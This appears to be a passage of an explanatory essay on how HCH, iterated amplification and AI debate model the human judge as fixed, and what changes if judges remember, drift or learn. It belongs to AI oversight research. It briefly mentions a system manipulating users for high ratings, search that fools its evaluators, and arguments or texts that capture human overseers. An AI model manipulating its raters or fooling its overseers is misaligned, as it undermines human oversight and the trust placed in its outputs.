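# Fixed-human assumptions in HCH, iterated amplification and AI debate

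## What do HCH, amplification and debate ask of the human?

HCH, iterated amplification and AI debate are proposals for supervising AI systems on questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and other AI safety researchers put them forward between 2016 and 2018. Each proposal gives a person a manageable piece of a large problem and relies on a procedure to turn such small judgments into a trustworthy answer to the whole problem.

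The definitions and proofs behind these proposals treat the person as a fixed function, so the same question gets the same answer, or at least the same probability of each answer, whatever the person heard beforehand. Real people remember earlier questions, learn from them, tire and change their minds. How much this matters depends on what each proposal needs the person to do.

### The supervision problem

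A machine-learning system learns from a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. For some tasks a program can supply the signal by scoring a finished game of Go, running tests on code or checking a formal proof. For others a person supplies it by demonstrating the task or rating attempts at it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described a further class of tasks "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can perform such a task or take in enough of it to judge an attempt. Several years of economic growth data would provide a signal for economic policy, but a very slow one. Faster substitutes are risky because a system rewarded for user satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

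Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, call this problem by its standard name, scalable oversight, which means giving AI systems accurate feedback during training although human judges have limited skill and time. Sometimes accurate feedback takes too much expert time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, but an expert who reads the entire contract produces only one training label. In other cases the judge lacks knowledge. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, point out that deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice may require knowledge of both medicine and law, and some questions need more areas of expertise than any one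 person has.

Automatic checking has not removed the need for human judgment. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider an AI agent carrying out a social science research project. The project involves many choices with several defensible options, and some unwritten requirements. For instance, the agent should not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then build the paper around the most surprising one. A test suite will not catch this mistake, and a human expert would have to read a great deal to have a chance of catching it.

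### The three schemes

HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano published the idea in January 2016 and reposted it under his username, as paulfchristiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*. Imagine a person, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he, too, had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult further copies, and the consultations form a tree. The tree does useful work only if Hugh breaks questions up instead of passing them on unchanged. One reader of the post gave the example of a mathematical conjecture: Hugh cannot prove it, but he sees that it would follow from three lemmas, so he sends each lemma to a copy, the copies split their lemmas further, and proofs travel back up. Another reader noted that HCH is really a family of schemes with two settings, which human to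 copy and how long each copy may think. Nobody can build the tree. Christiano offered it as a precise way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", which practical systems might approximate. (In a variant, strong HCH, a consulted copy can receive follow-up messages and continue from where it left off.)

Iterated amplification is a training method that aims to approximate the HCH tree without building it. In the amplification step, a person, H, answers a question after putting a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, to an AI system, X. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for this team of one person and several copies of X. In the distillation step, trainers teach X to reproduce the team's answers on its own, and the improved X assists H in the next round. At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help. Once X has learned to answer simple questions, H can use its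 answers to work out slightly harder ones, which X then learns too. To save human time, a second model, H′, learns to imitate H's choices and generates the training data in H's place. In the 2018 experiments, a hand-coded program played H on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The method learned these tasks almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers, but the experiments don't show how a person would behave in the role.

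In debate, two AI systems argue and a human judge picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules. Both debaters see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and the judge decides after reading the exchange. One debater's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the hope with a large change to a software project. The reviewing debater claims that one function returns a wrong value, and the coding debater traces through the function to defend it. The reviewer then objects to a single call to a software library, the coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The human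 can now settle the dispute by checking a version number, without reading the rest of the code.

In HCH and amplification, the person has to split questions sensibly and combine the replies carefully, whereas in debate they give a verdict, often on a point much narrower than the original question. Amplification and debate both use the person's answers or verdicts to train the AI system, so any peculiarities in them can end up in the system.

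### Oracles, verifiers and the fixed judge

Debate theory uses terms from computational complexity, the study of how much computing different problems require. An oracle is a black box that answers each question without showing how it reached the answer. The human-judgment oracle represents the person. The verifier is the limited procedure that applies the rules and decides the debate, and it can query the oracle when it needs a human judgment. In the software example, the verifier would follow the dispute down to the last disagreement and ask the oracle which version the live system runs.

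A debate protocol is good if it is complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest debater can win when the claim is true, and soundness means that a dishonest debater cannot reliably win when it is false. The 2023 definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantifies both. The verifier must accept a true claim with probability at least *c*, whatever the opponent does, and may accept a false claim with probability at most *s*, however its defender argues. The definition requires *c* to be above one half and *s* to be below it.

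What matters here is the kind of object that plays the human. In symbols, a fixed judge is a function

J: Q → A, or, for a judge whose answers vary, J: Q → Δ(A).

Q is the set of questions, including all the material in front of the judge. A is the set of answers, and Δ(A) is the set of probability distributions over answers. Irving and colleagues use the deterministic form, replacing the human with an algorithm that takes a statement and returns true or false. The 2023 paper uses both forms, and its random oracle draws an independent answer for each query. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate models human judgment as a black-box oracle.

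In the one experiment that Irving and colleagues reported, the judge was a fixed function, an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The researchers trained it in advance and froze it while two programs debated which digit the image showed. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them. Freezing the judge was sound practice, because training it alongside the debaters would have required knowing the truth during the game, but a human judge does not stay fixed from one debate to the next.

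A judge with state has a different type:

J: Q × S → A × S.

S is the set of states the human judge can be in. A state includes anything the judge retains from earlier questions that could change a later answer, such as memories, beliefs, trust, mood or fatigue. Given a question and a current state, the judge produces an answer and a new state. (If chance plays a part, the output is a distribution over such pairs.) A judge who starts in state s₀ and receives question q₁ gives answer a₁ and moves to state s₁, which is their state when they receive q₂. The second answer can therefore depend on q₁ as well as q₂. A fixed judge is the special case in which the answer to a given question does not depend on the state.

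One can treat any judge with state as a fixed function by counting the person's whole history as part of the question. This is legitimate, but it defeats most of the purpose of the schemes, which are efficient because they show the person only a small piece of a problem. If the question includes everything the person has judged that month, almost no question occurs twice, and the designers no longer control what the input contains.

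### State, noise, wording and error

Inconsistent answers don't always show that a judge carries state from one debate to the next. Suppose a judge reads a debate about whether a bridge design meets a safety code and answers yes. She then judges an unrelated debate in which one side argues persuasively that regulators ignored warnings about a drug. In the afternoon she judges the bridge debate again and answers no.

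She may have been undecided all along, answering yes six times in ten on this material. In that case the flip is noise, and it could have happened without the drug debate. Or perhaps the afternoon form asked whether the design *fails* to meet the code and the negative confused her, which would be an effect of wording. If the design does meet the code, her second answer is also an error, but a judge who said no both times would have made the same error consistently. State is involved only if the drug debate changed her in some way, such as making her newly suspicious of official assurances, that shifted the odds of her answer about the bridge.

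| | In symbols | Possible for a fixed judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | two independent draws from J(q) differ | yes |
| Wording effect | J(q) ≠ J(q′), though q and q′ mean the same | yes |
| Error | J(q) differs from the true answer | yes |
| State | the answer to q in state s differs from the answer to q in state s′ | no |

A single flip cannot tell these apart. An experimenter would need many judges, would give half of them the drug debate and half something neutral, chosen at random, and would then show everyone the identical bridge debate. If 60% of the neutral group approved the design and only 45% of the others did, the difference of 15 points would be carry-over, the effect of an earlier debate on a later judgment. (The figures are invented.)

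Noise is the mildest of the four, because repetition removes it. If each judge is right two times in three, a majority of eleven independent verdicts is right about 88% of the time. But if all eleven verdicts come from one person who remembers the first and sticks to it, the majority is still right only two times in three. State acts like noise only if every question goes to a new person drawn at random from the same large pool, so that whatever those people carry in their heads varies independently between questions. This fails when the same person returns, or when a debater can influence what the person brings along.

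An argument can be part of a question's wording or part of the judge's state. Irving and Askell contrast asking "Do you prefer A or B?" with asking the same question in light of some argument S. In the second case S is part of the question, and the judge can still count as fixed however strongly they respond to it. If the judge instead read S an hour earlier, while judging something else, and now gets the plain question, S is part of the judge's state. The answer may be the same either way, but someone who later inspects the question will find S only if it was in the wording.

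Theorists have studied human error more than human state. Buhl and colleagues list "good human input" among the assumptions of their safety argument, meaning that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions judges will face. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) let an adversary corrupt the verdict in up to *k* rounds of debate. They construct problems on which the debaters need to make only *d* mistakes with a faultless judge, but on which *k* bad verdicts force a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to *d* times *k*. Memory could cause some bad verdicts, but the model includes only their number, not what the judge remembers. If a lasting change of mind made every later verdict wrong, the number of bad verdicts would soon exceed any fixed *k*.

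A change in the judge's state can also reduce error. Irving and colleagues suggest that people may become better judges with practice, which would make them more accurate but break the assumption that the judge is fixed.

### Three time scales

The shortest scale is a single debate or consultation. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about where to go on holiday, in which one side says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge may prefer Bali at first because it sounds warmer, switch to Alaska when she learns that her passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and switch back when she learns that an expedited service takes only two weeks. She can still be treated as a fixed judge, because she gives one verdict on the complete exchange and every line of it is part of the question she is judging. Amplification similarly records each subquestion and reply in a transcript from which H′ learns.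 Treating the human as fixed becomes a problem when a procedure asks one person several separate questions during a debate and treats the answers as unconnected.

The same person judges one debate after another, perhaps for a whole working day. Irving and colleagues considered memory across debates, but only the debaters' memory. They wrote that each debate is an independent game and that, although the agents could use information from past debates, this does not change optimal play because the games are zero-sum. Their argument does not account for a judge who also remembers past debates. Lechner and colleagues place debates in a sequence, rounds 1 to T, in which the debaters gradually learn what convinces the verifier but the verifier stays the same throughout. In basic HCH, one person hardly ever handles a series of cases, because every consultation starts a new copy of the person.

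Training rounds stretch over weeks or months, and in the safety argument of Buhl and colleagues, training continues throughout deployment, so the system needs human judgments, or simulations of them, for as long as it is in use. Christiano and colleagues note that trainers must keep updating H′, the imitation of the human, because X keeps changing and H therefore sees different replies as training goes on. In their account, the change comes from X. If H also drifts, meaning that H's own standards of approval shift, H′ has to follow two changes at once, and it will be hard to tell from the transcripts which one produced a given answer.

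A judge can be steady on one of these timescales and unsteady on another. Someone might forget the details of each debate by the next morning, yet come to accept arguments they would once have rejected after a year of watching increasingly capable systems. An afternoon-long experiment could find no carry-over in such a person and could not detect the drift.

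## How does HCH keep each human episode short and fresh?

HCH avoids carry-over between questions by giving each one to a new copy of the same person. The copy has seen no other question in the tree, works for a limited time and returns only an answer. The ideal version has these properties by definition. Ought, a research organisation that tried to build a working system from the idea, had to use real workers, so it substituted short shifts, written notes and frequent changes of worker.

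### The definition and its two settings

Hugh's machine answers each question as Hugh would if he had the same machine. In symbols,

HCH(q) = H(q, HCH),

where H(q, M) is the answer Hugh gives to question q when he can consult a machine M. HCH appears on both sides, so this is an equation to solve, and it may have more than one solution.

Nobody can build a perfect imitator, so paulfchristiano defined three variants that keep the form of the equation but use something buildable:

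- HCHᴾ is a prediction algorithm P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- max-HCHᴬ is the output of a reinforcement-learning algorithm A, which learns from rewards, when it tries to get the highest rating from a person who has consulted max-HCHᴬ.
- HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ is a betting market's forecast of what a person will say after consulting HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ.

HCHᴾ differs from P's prediction of the ideal HCH. It will generally predict worse, but it is easier to implement because trainers can show a real person P's current predictions and record what the person says, whereas nobody can observe the ideal HCH. None of the variants can be more capable than the predictor, learner or traders inside it. Christiano guessed that max-HCHᴬ can probably match the abilities of its learner, and that the other two variants probably fall short of the abilities of their predictor and traders.

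Rafael Harth pointed out that HCH has two settings, the human *h* and each copy's thinking time *t*. Harth added that time must stop for the person asking a question until the copies below have worked out the reply.

In HCH, *h* has to be a person at a particular moment, complete with memories and mood, because Hugh on Monday morning and Hugh on Friday evening may answer differently. Using Friday-evening Hugh instead of Monday-morning Hugh would define a different HCH, equally precise but perhaps worse. In the notation of the previous section, *h* sets the starting state s₀, and a copy's answer is the answer part of J(q, s₀). The person can have state, as long as every copy starts from the same one. A copy can learn things and change its mind during its time *t*, but the new state disappears with the copy.

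### Equal questions, equal answers

If every copy starts from s₀, the same question gets the same answer anywhere in the tree, or the same probability of each answer if answers are partly random. When Hugh sends out two subquestions together, two copies can answer them in either order or at the same time, because neither copy can affect the other.

Suppose a school has £17,000 for repairs and wants to know whether it can afford both a new roof and a new boiler. The tree has three nodes. The person at the top asks one copy for the price of the roof and another for the price of the boiler, adds the two figures and compares the total with the budget. A fixed human prices the roof at £12,000 and the boiler at £4,000. The total is £16,000, so the answer is yes.

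Now suppose that one person with a memory serves all three nodes, and that her second estimate moves a quarter of the way towards her first. If she prices the roof first, at £12,000, she then prices the boiler at £6,000. If she prices the boiler first, she then prices the roof at £10,000.

| Who answers | Roof | Boiler | Total | Enough money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human, either order | £12,000 | £4,000 | £16,000 | yes |
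| One person, roof first | £12,000 | £6,000 | £18,000 | no |
| One person, boiler first | £10,000 | £4,000 | £14,000 | yes |

The figures are invented, but other figures could show the same problem. The school's answer now depends on a scheduling decision that somebody may have made for convenience. An inspector who read the three nodes separately might find nothing wrong, since £6,000 is a believable price for a boiler. The example also assumes that she just adds the two figures when she returns to the top. In reality she would remember making both estimates and might adjust for how unsure she had felt, whereas a fresh copy at the top would know only what the replies contained.

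### From one worker to a tree

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* builds schemes like HCH from simple parts. The basic unit is a human worker, H, who has 15 minutes for a short task. The schemes aim to combine many such workers to solve much larger tasks, such as deciding how to invest $100,000 to achieve the most social good. A scheme f(x, n) takes a task x and can call on H up to n times.

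With one call, the scheme can solve only what H can solve in 15 minutes. Iteration adds time by handing the task from worker to worker. Each receives the task, the number of calls remaining and the partial answer so far. With three calls this gives

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))).

The innermost worker starts from the placeholder "init", and the outermost produces the final answer. The total thinking time can be very long, but each worker has only 15 minutes to read the predecessor's notes and write new ones.

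Recursion lets a worker put subquestions to other workers, who can ask subquestions of their own. In Ought's example, a worker asked to calculate 351 × 5,019 might ask for 300 × 5,019 and 51 × 5,019 and add the replies. Each worker sees a workspace containing the question, the subquestions asked so far and the replies received. If there is no limit on the number of calls, the result is HCH. To keep the tree of calls finite, each workspace has a budget of calls. The worker decides how much of it each subquestion may use and gets back whatever is left over.

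These parts still cannot handle a list of a million items, because no worker could read it all to pass it on. Pointers, which are short labels that stand for data, solve this because a worker can open them or pass them on unopened. A worker asked to summarise a book might see the first few sentences and a pointer to the rest. Ought argues that with pointers, such a scheme could in principle carry out any computation, since each worker would need to perform only one step of a simple computer.

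Ought keeps the data "functional", a programming term meaning that a change creates a new version and leaves the old one as it was. This is meant to make the worker's job easy to describe: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." If workers could alter data that others were using in distant parts of the tree, they would be responsible for effects they could not see. A worker's memory can also have such effects. In the school example, the person's memory of the roof estimate affected the boiler estimate, although the tree has no link between those two nodes.

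Caching also relies on a fixed human. The system saves every answer and reuses it when the same question comes up. Another reader of paulfchristiano's post observed that an HCH tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches, but would need to prove it only once with a cache. If a worker chose a step without opening a pointer, the system can also reuse that step for any other data the pointer might stand for. For example, the steps for finding the length of one list also work for other lists.

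If the human is fixed and deterministic, caching changes only the amount of computation needed. If answers vary by chance, the cache stores one answer, possibly a bad one, and reuses it in every branch. If the person remembers earlier questions, the cache can also preserve carry-over from them. For example, if it stores the £6,000 boiler price from someone who had just priced a roof, every later question about that boiler will get the same figure, even in branches that have nothing to do with roofs.

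### Replacing a paused worker

It is easy to imagine freezing Hugh while he waits for answers to his subquestions. With a real worker, if the clock kept running, the entire tree below would have to finish within that worker's 15 minutes, which would defeat the purpose of asking. The system therefore has to stop the clock during the wait, but the worker can keep thinking. Someone who waits an hour for each of four replies has four extra hours to consider the task, so the 15-minute limit no longer does much to restrict how long they think.

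Ought considers three responses. The simplest is to accept the extra thinking time, which breaks one of the project's key constraints. A worker could instead write a small program in advance to combine the replies and never return to the task, but then nobody could reconsider after reading a surprising reply. Ought prefers to stop the clock at each subquestion and have a different worker take over when the reply arrives. Each handover loses whatever the previous worker had in mind, which Ought considers "probably acceptable" if workers can add notes to the workspace.

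The workspace takes the place of memory. Elsewhere in the taxonomy, Ought describes how to simulate an agent that lasts over several actions. The worker's input includes the agent's state, and the worker returns an updated state along with the action. This has the same form as the judge with state, J: Q × S → A × S, except that S is now a written record that anyone can inspect and pass on.

However, a written record leaves things out. The first worker may have asked about the boiler because the old pipes looked doubtful, but if the notes don't mention the pipes, the next worker sees only a question and a price. Letting workers delete or overwrite notes makes a newcomer an even less exact substitute for one continuous worker, who would have seen the earlier versions as well as the latest. Under Ought's response, each worker would have 15 minutes to make a single change to the workspace, instead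 of taking several actions in that time.

Ought treats people outside the system differently from the workers inside it. Each message between the system and a user changes the situation, so the taxonomy proposes a special pointer to the user that nobody can copy or use more than once. Each message changes a worker too, but Ought can ignore this as long as the next message goes to someone else who has not already worked on other parts of the tree.

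### Weak and strong HCH

In weak HCH, each copy answers one question and then stops existing, while strong HCH also allows communication that can continue. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable summary of his views, describes strong HCH as a tree whose members can also talk to each other directly and use a shared external memory. Zhu noted that most people used "HCH" for the weak version, while Christiano had come to mean the strong one.

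In Ought's description of follow-up messages, a worker who creates an agent receives a pointer to it, @1. Sending a message to @1 produces a reply and a new pointer, @2, which stands for the agent after that exchange. A message to @2 produces another reply and @3. The older pointers still work, so a worker can send @2 two different follow-up questions without either affecting the reply to the other. For example, after receiving a price for the boiler, the worker can ask @2 what the price would be if the pipes were sound, then go back to @2 and ask what it would be if they were not.

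An agent of this kind has state, because its second reply can depend on the first message. It is still a fixed function of its message history. If it starts from s₀ and receives messages m₁ to mₖ, its latest answer is

aₖ = G(m₁, …, mₖ).

(If the agent's answers are partly random, the history includes its own earlier replies and G gives the probability of each answer.) The previous section argued against treating an ordinary judge's whole history as part of the question, because designers would lose control of the question's contents. In strong HCH, the history contains only the messages that other members of the tree sent to this agent, and the system can record them.

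Shared memory could bring back the dependence on order. If two copies write to the same place, what a third copy reads depends on who wrote last. Ought's rule that every change creates a new version avoids this.

A living person does not fit the scheme, as Ought acknowledges under the heading "Humans are not functional data structures". Nobody can save a worker's state and resume from it several times. After answering the question about sound pipes, a worker cannot return to the moment before hearing it. Ought again substitutes the workspace. Different people handle different messages to the same pointer, and the system relies on the notes to put them in "roughly comparable mental states". This is a much weaker condition than starting from the same s₀. Real workers differ in knowledge, motivation and ability, as Ought acknowledges when it discusses pay and incentives, and shared notes will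 not remove those differences. If the system assigns workers at random, the differences mostly add noise.

The problem is less severe for AI systems because engineers can save a language model's state and restart it from the same point as often as they like. Zhu advises against picturing humans inside the boxes of HCH. In Christiano's plan, each box would hold an AI assistant that is cautious about whether it is really helping and checks with its overseers when unsure. A tree of such assistants could have identical starting states, as the definition requires, but the people who train and assess them still could not.

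### More than one solution

Suppose Hugh is asked whether a bridge is safe, passes the question to the machine unchanged and repeats the reply. For this question, the defining equation reduces to HCH(q) = HCH(q), which is true whatever the machine returns, so the equation does not determine the answer.

In the comments on paulfchristiano's post, cousin_it raised a more worrying possibility. There might be a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same text. If Hugh consults the machine at least once on every question, a machine that always returns this text would satisfy the definition, because Hugh would read the text and return it, as the machine had predicted. Cousin_it also imagined a solution in which HCH is irrationally convinced of something, such as the existence of God, but maintains that it cannot communicate the proof. Cousin_it asked whether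 a practical approximation of HCH would arrive at a good solution even if one exists.

Christiano agreed that HCH has a whole class of solutions if the queries are not "well-founded", that is, if some chains of consultation never end. He thought that if one of these solutions is bad, designers need to work to rule it out. He would not count on a method "magically finding the answer".

Ought's budgets are one way to ensure that HCH has exactly one solution, provided the human is fixed. A copy with no calls left has to answer alone, so its answers depend only on Hugh. A copy with one call left can consult only copies with none, so its answers are determined too, and the same reasoning applies at each level up to the top of the tree. If the person remembers earlier episodes, the first step fails, because even someone who consults nobody may answer the same question differently depending on what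 came before.

A harmful text can spread through a finite tree despite a budget. If one copy near the bottom writes a text that captures its readers, the copy above will read it and pass it up. Using fresh copies does not prevent this, because the text captures its reader within a single episode and every copy of Hugh has the same weaknesses. A mixed group of workers might do better, because a text that captures one worker may not capture another.

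### Why keep the episodes short?

One reason to keep each episode short is to make the human's behaviour predictable. Ought limits the visible part of a workspace to a fixed size so that the worker's policy, the rule mapping what the worker sees to what they do, is finite. Ought's later guide, *Factored Cognition*, describes the general approach as splitting sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks", and links it to direct supervision of the reasoning steps. A supervisor can check one short step against its written input far more easily than they could check a month of private thought.

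Short episodes are also easier to imitate. A thousand hours of human work can supply a learning system with 4,000 examples of 15-minute tasks, but only 25 examples of tasks that take a 40-hour week. Freshness also helps, because the system receives only the question and the workspace as input. If the worker also draws on memories of earlier tasks, some of the answers will vary for reasons the system cannot learn.

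The remaining reason is to limit exposure to harmful inputs. Zhu warns that some input, such as a "weirdly compelling argument", might cause a group of well-meaning agents to "go insane" and work against the person they were meant to help. Christiano calls reducing the number of such inputs "security amplification". A worker who sees little material is less likely to meet a harmful argument, and changing workers stops the effects from building up in one person. Zhu describes a similar limit on the first AI assistant in the process. Trainers could restrict how long it can reflect, to keep it too weak to do anything dangerous that its overseer would not recognise.

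Ought takes this further with meta-execution, in which workers handle a task without seeing all of it. Pointers hide the text, and workers open as much as they need, a word or even a letter at a time. If reading the whole text would make a person malfunction, reading it in pieces may avoid the harm. This should work better against a long, seductive argument than against a three-word slogan, which might fit in a single piece. It also makes ordinary work harder, because a sound argument may be just as difficult to follow in pieces. paulfchristiano recognised that, in general, guarding the human more makes the system more likely to reflect that person's interests but less capable.

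## What is lost if no human works long enough to learn?

Short, fresh episodes protect HCH from carry-over, but they also stop anyone in the tree from learning much. A student becomes good at calculus by working through problems for months. A copy of Hugh can practise only until its episode ends, and then everything it learned is lost except what it put in its answer. Critics and defenders of HCH disagree about whether a large enough tree can make up for this.

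The tree keeps whatever Hugh knew beforehand. If the starting state s₀ includes a doctorate in physics, every copy has one. The dispute is about skills and ideas that nobody in the tree has at the start and that one person would need years to acquire.

### From no calculus to general relativity

Optimists think an HCH tree's replies and notes can hold the knowledge that one person would otherwise have to learn. Someone choosing where to live might have hundreds of cities to consider, each with dozens of neighbourhoods. With enough time, she could investigate them all herself. In the tree, one copy of her could check a single neighbourhood's safety and another its prices. A third could combine their reports, and further copies could compare neighbourhoods two at a time until one was left, so no copy would need to know the whole housing market.

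Physics is harder to divide, because later steps use concepts that somebody has to develop first. In the comments on paulfchristiano's post, cousin_it asked what HCH could achieve if the tree had ten levels and each person could think for one day and make ten queries. Christiano replied that this was roughly enough to "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if workers could use pointers, which are labels that stand for data. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

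Such a tree would contain about 1.1 billion people, who together would do about three million years of work, though no individual would work for more than a day. The work could take longer than ten consecutive days, because each person can wait for one reply before asking the next question.

Cousin_it answered that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like for people at different levels of the tree. Christiano did not reply in that thread. His estimate requires the tree to invent and use calculus even though none of its members is fluent in it. A copy that needs the derivative of a product could find the rule in the notes and apply it. It is harder to see how any copy would think of describing gravity as the curvature of space and time after knowing the relevant mathematics for at most a day.

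### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point in a 2018 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. He imagined copies of an agent that starts out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day and is shut down when the day ends. He asked how a system of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses information about second derivatives. He chose this example because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus understand it well enough to use it.

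The agents could succeed without understanding anything if each performed single steps of a program for an intelligent machine. But Yudkowsky argued that the scheme would then no longer be safe, because an agent's good intentions apply only to things the agent understands. He compared the system to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the person inside cannot use that understanding to order the food they like.

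Christiano replied that systems become misaligned when something in them optimises for the wrong goal. He hoped to start with weak agents that do not do this and combine them without introducing such optimisation. He was not assuming that safe parts always make a safe whole, and he agreed that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful optimisation between them. Whether they can become capable without doing so depends on how far intellectual work can be divided, and Christiano wanted experiments to settle that.

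The argument continued in the LessWrong comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Christiano asked a critic whether 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, really couldn't match one scientist working for a year. The critic thought they probably could, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, unless they became "human transistors" in a machine they did not understand.

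The critic's reason was that catching up on earlier work takes time. If an episode lasts T and reading the earlier work takes r, each worker adds only T − r of new work. A scientist with a week who needs two days to catch up has five days left. If a task needs five hours of new work and each worker has ten minutes, thirty workers are enough when they have nothing to read. If reading takes eight minutes, the task needs 150 workers, and if it takes ten, no number of workers will finish it.

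This calculation assumes that every worker has to absorb everything. Christiano thought that the knowledge could be divided. One worker could handle condition A on a theory and another condition B, while a third reasons about "the theory that satisfies both". He claimed that anything people can formalise can be distributed like this. Intuition would then only be a faster way to reach conclusions that a very large tree could reach slowly by following formal rules.

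Creative insight is a harder case, because there may be no rules to follow. Christiano suggested that the tree could instead generate huge numbers of candidate solutions and have copies evaluate them. He acknowledged that such a powerful search might find a candidate that fools its evaluators, so the tree would also need a secure way to evaluate solutions in small steps.

Another commenter worried about problems in which progress on one branch should change how people work on the others. Christiano answered that workers can rerun another branch in full whenever they need its results. This would be extremely wasteful in a real organisation, but in iterated amplification nobody runs the full tree, because the AI system has already learned to reproduce the answers of its lower parts. Iterated amplification moves some of the learning from the human to the AI system, which retains it from one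 training round to the next.

### Skills that nobody can write down

Some knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it but cannot fully explain it. A radiologist, for example, may recognise a tumour on a scan without being able to list the features she relied on. In the discussion of *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Christiano credited Wei Dai with a strong argument from such cases. Such a skill is stored in a person's brain and works only on the kind of input that person trained on. If the system shows workers tiny fragments to protect them from harmful inputs, the radiologist never sees a whole scan and cannot use her training.

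Christiano accepted that amplification could recover such a skill only by learning it again from scratch, which might mean collecting new data from the world. He did not think this was fatal. The tree needs a good general method for turning data into decisions, and it could apply that method to scans and patient records as they came in. For him, the question was whether people with no training in radiology could together reach any level of ability. This position is consistent, but it requires the system to rediscover what an available expert already knows.

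In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, zhukeepa asked the question about mathematical intuition. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, and later mathematicians have proved nearly all of them correct. In one anecdote, someone asks him about a street with houses numbered 1 to *n*. For which house *x* do the numbers to its left add up to the same total as the numbers to its right? This amounts to solving

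x² = n(n + 1)/2,

and if the street has between 50 and 500 houses, the only solution is house 204 out of 288. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, a type of nested fraction, that gave the solutions for streets of every length. He explained that he had known the form of the answer the minute he heard the problem.

Zhukeepa accepted that explicit steps of reasoning can verify Ramanujan's results, but saw no reason to expect such steps to reproduce the intuitions that led him to those results. This doubt also applies to supervision, because Christiano hoped that HCH could "epistemically dominate" the AI systems it oversees, which roughly means having all the knowledge they have. If an AI system proved theorems as Ramanujan did, HCH might first have to discover how the system worked. One commenter thought that the resources needed for this could grow much faster than those needed to run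 the system. Another suggested that HCH could reject any computation it failed to understand within a fixed budget, which is safer but means doing without the theorems.

Another commenter thought people exaggerate Ramanujan's flashes of insight. The commenter said that an experienced mathematician could see within a minute that the street puzzle leads to Pell's equation, which is famously connected to continued fractions, and that people notice such connections after hundreds or thousands of hours in one area. This makes Ramanujan less mysterious, but it does not help HCH in a new area, where no copy will ever have spent those hours.

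Experienced people also contribute without being asked. Someone who tried a method last week and saw it fail can warn a colleague who proposes it. In HCH, the person who tried it answers one question and is then gone, so the colleague would have to think to ask whether anyone had tried it.

### What workplaces suggest

Companies already divide intellectual work, and critics of HCH consider the results discouraging. They expect a business owner who knows no law, working with a lawyer who doesn't know her business, to write a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contract law. One engineer described projects on which the best solution to a laser problem was to change the software, which is hard to see without understanding both lasers and software.

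Defenders reply that HCH consists of copies of one person who share the same goals, so they have less reason for office politics than a company's employees do. Defenders add that designers can work out a detailed procedure once and use it at every node, whereas a company has to train each employee. The critics answer that even small firms whose members want the same thing have trouble coordinating, and that the trouble seems to grow with size. Neither side has evidence from an organisation whose staff are identical and forget everything after each task.

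Aghayi and LaToza studied a narrower kind of work, comparing ordinary programming with microtask programming, which splits a project into small, self-contained tasks. With microtasks, newcomers got started 3.7 times as fast. Individual developers were 1.3 times less productive, but a team seven times as large completed the project 5.76 times as fast, with no significant difference in code quality. Programming suits this approach because a developer can often write a function from a description of what it should do. The result suggests that working in short tasks does little harm once somebody has found good places to divide the work.

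### Ought's relay

Ought designed an experiment called relay programming to study factored cognition, the splitting of reasoning into small tasks. Players worked on problems like those on Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles solved by writing programs. Each player had ten minutes to read earlier players' notes in a shared document, make some progress and leave notes for the next. One person suggested a puzzle that asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged into exactly five cubes, and was 75% confident of solving it alone in five hours. Before anyone had played, a sceptic predicted that a relay would be more than fifty times slower, which would take over 1,500 players at ten minutes each.

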